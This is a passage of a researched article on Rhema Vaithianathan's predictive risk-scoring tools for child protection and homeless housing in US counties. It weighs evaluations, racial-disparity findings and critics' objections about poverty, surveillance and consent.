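Douglas County, Colorado, commissioned the first call-screening tool that CSDA built outside Pennsylvania. The centre published its methods report on the Douglas County Decision Aide in December 2019. It built another tool for Larimer County, also in Colorado, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested this tool in a randomised trial. The tool also gives a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal, but it uses only child welfare records, and the teams were free to ignore the score. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe counties in Colorado were all using such tools in April 2024. CSDA also won a three-year contract to build a tool for Northampton County,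 Pennsylvania.

The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which began in August 2020, sets which homeless people get priority for long-term housing. In 2019 about 800 places came free, and more than 2,000 households qualified for one. The county had ranked applicants with a questionnaire that took up to 45 minutes and included questions about drug use and selling sex. Some who completed it had no real chance of a place. The new model uses records the county already holds, so applicants don't have to answer the questions but have less control over what the county considers. In February 2021 AUT reported that the county was using the model.

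Hello Baby, which Allegheny County started in September 2020, is the closest of these programmes to the plan that New Zealand gave up. It offers information to all parents of newborns and more intensive help to families with greater needs. Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby* explains that the model uses records of births, child protection, homelessness and the justice system to identify the families most likely to have a child removed before the age of three. Parents can also ask for the intensive help, and professionals can refer them. Because a high score makes a family eligible for more help, Tolley's objection to calculating scores and then doing nothing would not apply.

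Los Angeles County uses the model after the decision to investigate. Its child protection department began a pilot in three offices in August 2021. Each night the model flagged about one in ten new investigations, those with the highest risk of removal, and supervisors received a notice that these needed "enhanced support". The aim was to keep inexperienced social workers from handling difficult cases without help. Supervisors could also open a summary of the family's history, which was otherwise slow to put together from the state's old computer system.

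Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (2022) that the model had an AUC of 83% on past cases. Of the children the model would have flagged, 57% went into foster care within two years, compared with 8% of the others. But it would not have flagged nearly six in ten of the children who went into foster care. This matters less than it would in call screening, because the county was investigating those families anyway. Los Angeles was also on the April 2024 list of places using a tool.

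(The department used the same model to look for the opposite mistake. It picked out low-risk reports about Black children that screeners had sent for investigation, so that staff could review whether the investigation had been necessary.)

### From AUT Ventures to SDA

At first the university sold this work through its commercial arm, AUT Ventures, which handled the legal and financial side of Vaithianathan's consultancy so that she could concentrate on the research. Her clients through this arrangement included Allegheny and Douglas counties and the Children's Data Network.

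A company called Social Data Analytics has since taken over at least some of the American business. In a notice on BidNet Direct, a website for public tenders, a state's Office of Homeless Services wrote that it could not renew a contract with AUT Ventures for a statewide assessment tool because AUT Ventures no longer did business in the United States and had "created another company" to offer the same services there. The notice does not name the state.

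San Francisco's plans show in more detail what the company, Social Data Analytics LLC (SDA), sells. In April 2026 two officials at the city's Human Services Agency asked its commission to approve a contract with SDA from July 2026 to June 2029. *New Contract* (Miller and Zapien, 2026) puts the cost at $464,000, plus up to $46,400 for contingencies. The main product combines a model that uses about 300 variables with a tool for supervisors of investigations, and closely resembles the Los Angeles pilot. SDA would also supply tools for open cases, call screening, staff workloads and mapping family relationships.

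The agency proposed to hire SDA without competing bids. It argued that no other commercial product of this kind was designed only for child welfare, and that SDA's tools had already worked on the agency's own computers and data. That experience came from a research partnership in which the Children's Data Network had been using the tools to analyse San Francisco's records since 2022. The University of North Carolina joined in 2024. Not having to repeat the setup and testing probably saves the city money, but without other bids it is hard to know whether the price is good.

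Vaithianathan's role in SDA, if any, is unclear. The San Francisco papers don't mention her. They name Stephanie Cuccaro-Alamin, who worked on the Los Angeles pilot, as a consultant and set aside money for data science by a separate firm, SDA Limited. The procurement notice names AUT Ventures, not Vaithianathan, as the company's creator. The centre and the company have worked together, with SDA sponsoring a workshop on child welfare research that CSDA hosted in 2025. In the 2024 version of their article with Rittenhouse, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein disclosed that Allegheny County had hired them to build its tool and that they still worked with the county, but the disclosure doesn't mention SDA. None of these documents names Vaithianathan as an owner, director or employee of the company, or says who owns it now.

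## Her case for risk scores in public services and the objections to it

Vaithianathan's case for risk scores starts with the records public agencies already hold. In the Centre for Public Impact's *How data analytics can help protect vulnerable children*, an undated interview from when she was co-director of CSDA, she said these records often reveal a child's difficult circumstances from birth, yet help tends to come only after a bad outcome. Social workers can't read everything about every adult and child in a household, so she wants a model to summarise it for them. She also said the technology can help children only if it changes which of them get services, or what those services are.

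She thinks scores also let managers see how their own agency makes decisions. In *Big Data, Smaller Bureaucracy*, a newspaper column from October 2016, she wrote that Allegheny County's managers could now pinpoint where they were neglecting children in great need, and that a former "black-box" had become transparent. This overstates what the score could show, because she described it as measuring how severe the reports were, while the version then in use predicted whether a child would be removed from home or reported again.

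In the same column she predicted that by 2040 data could shrink each of New Zealand's ministries to fit in a small villa. She argued that ministries mainly monitor services and collect information for planning, and that a good data system could do both faster. She wanted the savings to go to frontline services, and hoped everybody would accept the system's figures as "perfectly apolitical".

In October 2015, less than three months after Tolley's veto became public, the Cabinet appointed her to the working group in charge of the Data Futures Partnership, which was to draw up guidelines on the ethics of using data. AUT (2015) quoted her as wanting projects that "may enrage us" but would get people talking.

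In a lecture in September 2019, she listed her conditions for using such tools: leadership by the agency, transparency and fairness, a voice for the community, a team from several disciplines, ethical review and independent evaluation. According to UQ's Institute for Social Science Research (2019), she warned that uses of data without social licence or human control can become unacceptable very quickly. Her examples were the political data firm Cambridge Analytica and COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending.

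Allegheny County can claim to have met most of these conditions. It published the model's methods and paid for outside evaluations. Its Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) includes an ethical review and the county's response. But Tim Dare, who wrote the review with Eileen Gambrill, had been the ethics member of Vaithianathan's New Zealand team.

She restated her case on 10 February 2026 in *Can AI improve decision-making and outcomes when it comes to children's care*, a webinar for CELCIS, a Scottish centre on children's care. She argued that more information improves decisions only up to a point, beyond which people rely on a few favourite facts, and different workers choose different ones. She therefore favours a score alongside a short selection of records. She admitted that the tools are weaker on sexual abuse, because the families concerned often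 have little history with the agency. She also told agency leaders that if lower costs were all the technology could offer, "I'd quit today". That is hard to reconcile with the villa she wrote about in 2016, though she was discussing head offices then and wanted the money to go to the front line.

### Whether the tools make children safer

According to the notes to a July 2023 podcast, Crampton and Vaithianathan's *Data analytics for social impact (part one)*, her approach substantially reduced child hospitalisation in the United States. That is a much stronger claim than that a model ranks children accurately. Her team's 2020 study of hospital injuries, reviewed in Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023), is evidence about whether high scores identify children in danger, but it can't show that giving staff the scores prevents injuries.

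Allegheny County commissioned Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford University researchers, to study the tool's effects. Their *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 34,000 reported afterwards. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose, though part of the gain faded. Decisions to dismiss a report may have become slightly less accurate. The rate of investigation stopped falling.

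Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an American group that campaigns against needless intervention in families, saw the same evaluation as strong evidence against the tool. In NCCPR (2019), he wrote that the tool was extending intervention to more families with "no actual evidence that children are safer". He also criticized the measure of accuracy because it relied on the conclusions of the agency's own investigators. That criticism is reasonable, since an investigator's decision to take a case further doesn't prove that the child was in danger.

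A second Stanford evaluation, in 2023, followed children for six months. According to the county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), repeat reports fell after the county adopted the tool, while they rose among children with abuse allegations that the county must investigate whatever the score. But repeat reports did not fall in the highest-risk group, the children the tool is mainly meant to find. The period after adoption also included the first year of the pandemic, and the county had changed other policies in the meantime.

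The best evidence comes from the trial in Larimer County, Colorado. Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills studied 4,681 children whose households had been randomly assigned to one of two groups. The team deciding whether to investigate could look up the score for one group after hearing the report read out, but the software hid it for the other. A household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The outcome data came from hospitals across the state, so they did not depend on the agency's own judgements.

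Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Grimon and Mills also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in that group. The p-value was 0.046, which means if the tool did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in twenty. They had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them or their most striking comparison, a 60% fall in the share of children in the worst 1% of the index.

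The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history and let them think harder about the new allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that requiring an investigation above a set score would probably have done worse than letting staff decide. This estimate is a reason not to make Allegheny's default for high scores stricter.

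In the webinar, Vaithianathan described the trials of her tools as the work of independent researchers. Grimon and Mills are outside her team, but their trial was not wholly independent of it. CSDA built the tool and ran the randomisation, which contained a coding error that Grimon and Mills had to correct for. The study also belongs to a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Grimon and Mills mention another trial of a similar tool, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022), which found slightly shorter meetings but lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children.

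Vaithianathan's own team reports a larger benefit in Los Angeles. In July 2026, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, including Vaithianathan, wrote that deaths and near-deaths after high-risk investigations were 23% less frequent in the three pilot offices than after comparable investigations elsewhere in the county. The result was statistically significant, but there were only three pilot offices, and they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the tool. The county added the last of its 19 offices to the programme in June 2026, leaving none outside it for future comparisons.

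A larger randomised trial, run without the developers and using hospital records to measure outcomes, would settle whether the Colorado result holds elsewhere. A county that introduces a tool office by office could run such a trial cheaply by choosing the order of the offices at random.

### Whether they widen racial gaps

People disagree about the tool's effect on racial disparities partly because they compare it with different things. In 2022 the Associated Press reported that Carnegie Mellon University researchers had compared the Allegheny algorithm's recommendations with what staff did. The algorithm had flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for a "mandatory" investigation, and staff had disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives the main finding in its title.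 The county called the research "hypothetical" because staff can always overrule the tool.

The county prefers to compare decisions made with the tool to those made before it existed. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says in *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that the gap between Black and white investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Both sides could be right, because staff who use the tool may treat Black and white families more equally than the algorithm would on its own and more equally than staff did without it.

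The county's summary of the second Stanford evaluation compares its results with those of Rittenhouse and colleagues, who include Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. The percentages show how much of the original Black–white gap disappeared.

| Gap between Black and white children | Stanford evaluation, commissioned by the county | Study by Rittenhouse and the tool's developers |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 32%, not significant | 46%, significant |
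| Cases opened for services | 92%, significant | 91%, significant |
| Removals from home | 100% within six months, not significant | 73% within three months, significant |

The figures for opened cases are the most persuasive. The Stanford team found that the same gap shrank by only 15% among reports that the county had to investigate anyway, where the tool played no part.

Other results are less favourable. The Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool evaluation* (2019) presented a smaller racial gap in case openings as a key finding. But Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince had also found that the gain in accuracy faded faster for Black children, and that the tool did more to sustain the rate of investigation for them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found no significant change in disparities. They studied a period when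 a technical fault fed wrong data into the tool. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although they could not see the correct one.

Vaithianathan said in the webinar that randomised trials had "consistently found a reduction" in racial disparities. She thinks this is because staff tend to confuse race with risk until they see that most Black families have low scores. The Colorado trial gives her some support, because teams with access to the scores investigated fewer low-scoring Black children without a detectable rise in harm. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and Grimon and Mills advise caution. The county's 2023 table marks the narrowing of the racial gap in hospital visits as statistically significant, but Grimon and Mills say in the February 2026 version of their paper that it is not.

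The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected to the design of the Allegheny tool as well as its results. According to the AI Incident Database, the ACLU's analysis found higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, write that the ACLU treats the developers' technical choices as policy choices that escape democratic control. For example, combining scores across a household makes people "risky by association". This objection is hard to reconcile with Vaithianathan's hope for apolitical figures, because somebody has to decide whether to predict removals or repeat reports. Her own team changed its choice in 2018, partly because of race.

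California gave up its model over racial equity and also because, according to NCCPR (2022), the state's social services department concluded that the model overlooked real threats to children. But Putnam-Hornstein said in the 2026 webinar that every jurisdiction she and Vaithianathan had partnered with was still using their tools. She may have been counting only places that had put a tool into service, which would leave out California and New Zealand.

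Los Angeles County DCFS found no increase in racial disparities in its pilot offices, according to its *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (2024). To look for needless investigations of Black families, staff reviewed 40 low-scoring reports, involving 81 children, in which nobody had alleged physical or sexual abuse and investigators had confirmed nothing. They still concluded that the hotline had been right to send these reports for investigation, because many of the families needed follow-up and services. Many of the reports involved domestic violence.

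Vaithianathan also co-authored a study with an unfavourable result about one of her own tools. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied Allegheny's switch from a questionnaire to her model for ranking homeless people. The questionnaire had tended to give white clients higher scores, while the model scored Black and white clients similarly, but the racial gap in who received services did not shrink. When the county's records on a client are poor, staff also use a shorter questionnaire and keep the higher of the two scores. White clients were about twice as likely to be given this questionnaire, which contributed to the gap, as did eligibility rules on matters such as veteran status.

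In child protection, much of the reassuring evidence compares Black and white families with similar scores. If past surveillance has filled Black families' files with minor reports, the same score may mean less danger for a Black child than for a white one. Researchers could test this in a county with many Black families by checking whether Black and white children with the same score later suffer serious injuries at the same rate. They would also need a trial with far more than 170 Black children to find out how the scores affect decisions.

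### Poverty, surveillance and families' consent

Virginia Eubanks, an American political scientist, devoted a chapter of her book *Automating Inequality* to the Allegheny tool. She mainly objects that the county's data come largely from public services, which poor families use most, so the model can treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Wexler cited the chapter in a comment at the online magazine Statecraft, alleging that an interview about the tool whitewashed the evidence of bias.

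A writer at Reimagining Social Work makes a similar argument about New Zealand, calling the problem "visibility bias". Families who receive benefits or send their children to schools in poor areas meet more of the professionals who report abuse. The writer accepts that poverty raises the risk of abuse, but thinks child protection records exaggerate the difference. Keddell (2026), in *Predictive risk decision-making tools in child welfare*, adds that the scores are not necessarily more accurate than human judgement. Shion Guha, a computer scientist who spoke at the same webinar as Vaithianathan, argued that such models learn how agencies intervene rather than the underlying harm.

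The developers' best reply comes from hospital records in Colorado, where children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. The child protection agency does not decide who goes to hospital, so this is good evidence that the scores measure more than surveillance. It doesn't fully separate danger from poverty, because some of those visits, such as avoidable emergencies for asthma, may also reflect poor access to health care. A survey of maltreatment in a random sample of all families, which the writer at Reimagining Social Work says New Zealand lacks, would show how far the records misrepresent maltreatment.

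The model can also score families too low when the agency has few records on them. Since July 2025, three Los Angeles offices have used it to find investigations that staff might safely drop or pass to community services, which partly answers Wexler's complaint about a wider net. Over five months it flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations for review. Staff in all three offices told Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues that some of the flagged neglect reports clearly needed investigation. Those families had low scores because the agency knew little about them.

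Families' views of the tools depend on what researchers ask them. For a study published in 2019, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein, Chouldechova and two others worked with a child protection agency and asked staff and community members about particular design choices. According to a summary by De-Arteaga and colleagues, people's comfort with a tool depended on their general distrust of the child welfare system and on whether and how staff and families would learn about the risk.

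Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked instead whether agencies should use these models at all. Chouldechova was a co-author of this study too. The researchers worked independently of any agency and held seven workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system. Most participants opposed the existing models. Some wanted to use data to evaluate the agencies themselves, or to advise teachers and doctors when not to report a family. The researchers found participants through personal contacts and a parents' organisation, and most lived in New York or California, so the workshops are weak evidence of what families in Pittsburgh want. A survey of randomly chosen families who had been reported in a county with such a tool would be better evidence, though the county would still have to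 decide how much weight to give their answers.

In Los Angeles, Putnam-Hornstein said, the developers and the county held more than two dozen meetings with community groups to hear concerns and explain how they would use the model. That is real consultation, but consulting a community is different from letting it refuse the model. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, in *Dividing and Conquering Families* (2023), sees the model as part of a system of "family policing", and better explanations are unlikely to win it over. Staff opinion is also divided. Vaithianathan said that workers "love" getting information in seconds that they used to count up by hand, while Saxena and Guha cite research in which Allegheny's call screeners knew little about how the tool worked and considered it unreliable.

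Joanna Redden, who studies government algorithms at Western University in Canada, questioned in the webinar whether staff need a score at all. She described a database in Manchester, England, that gave caseworkers a limited set of up-to-date records from other services but no prediction. Putnam-Hornstein replied that some workers don't want other agencies' records unless they also get help weighing them, and Vaithianathan said nobody can process so much information. Redden answered that the Manchester system was small by design.

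The existing studies don't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of having a quick summary of the family's history. The Los Angeles tool gives supervisors both a warning and a summary, and either could explain the fall in deaths and near-deaths. One supervisor said that finding the history had previously taken 41 clicks. In Colorado the teams saw only a score, but the comparison group had no summary to use instead. To measure what the prediction itself adds, a trial would have to give every team the same short summary and show the score to only half of them.
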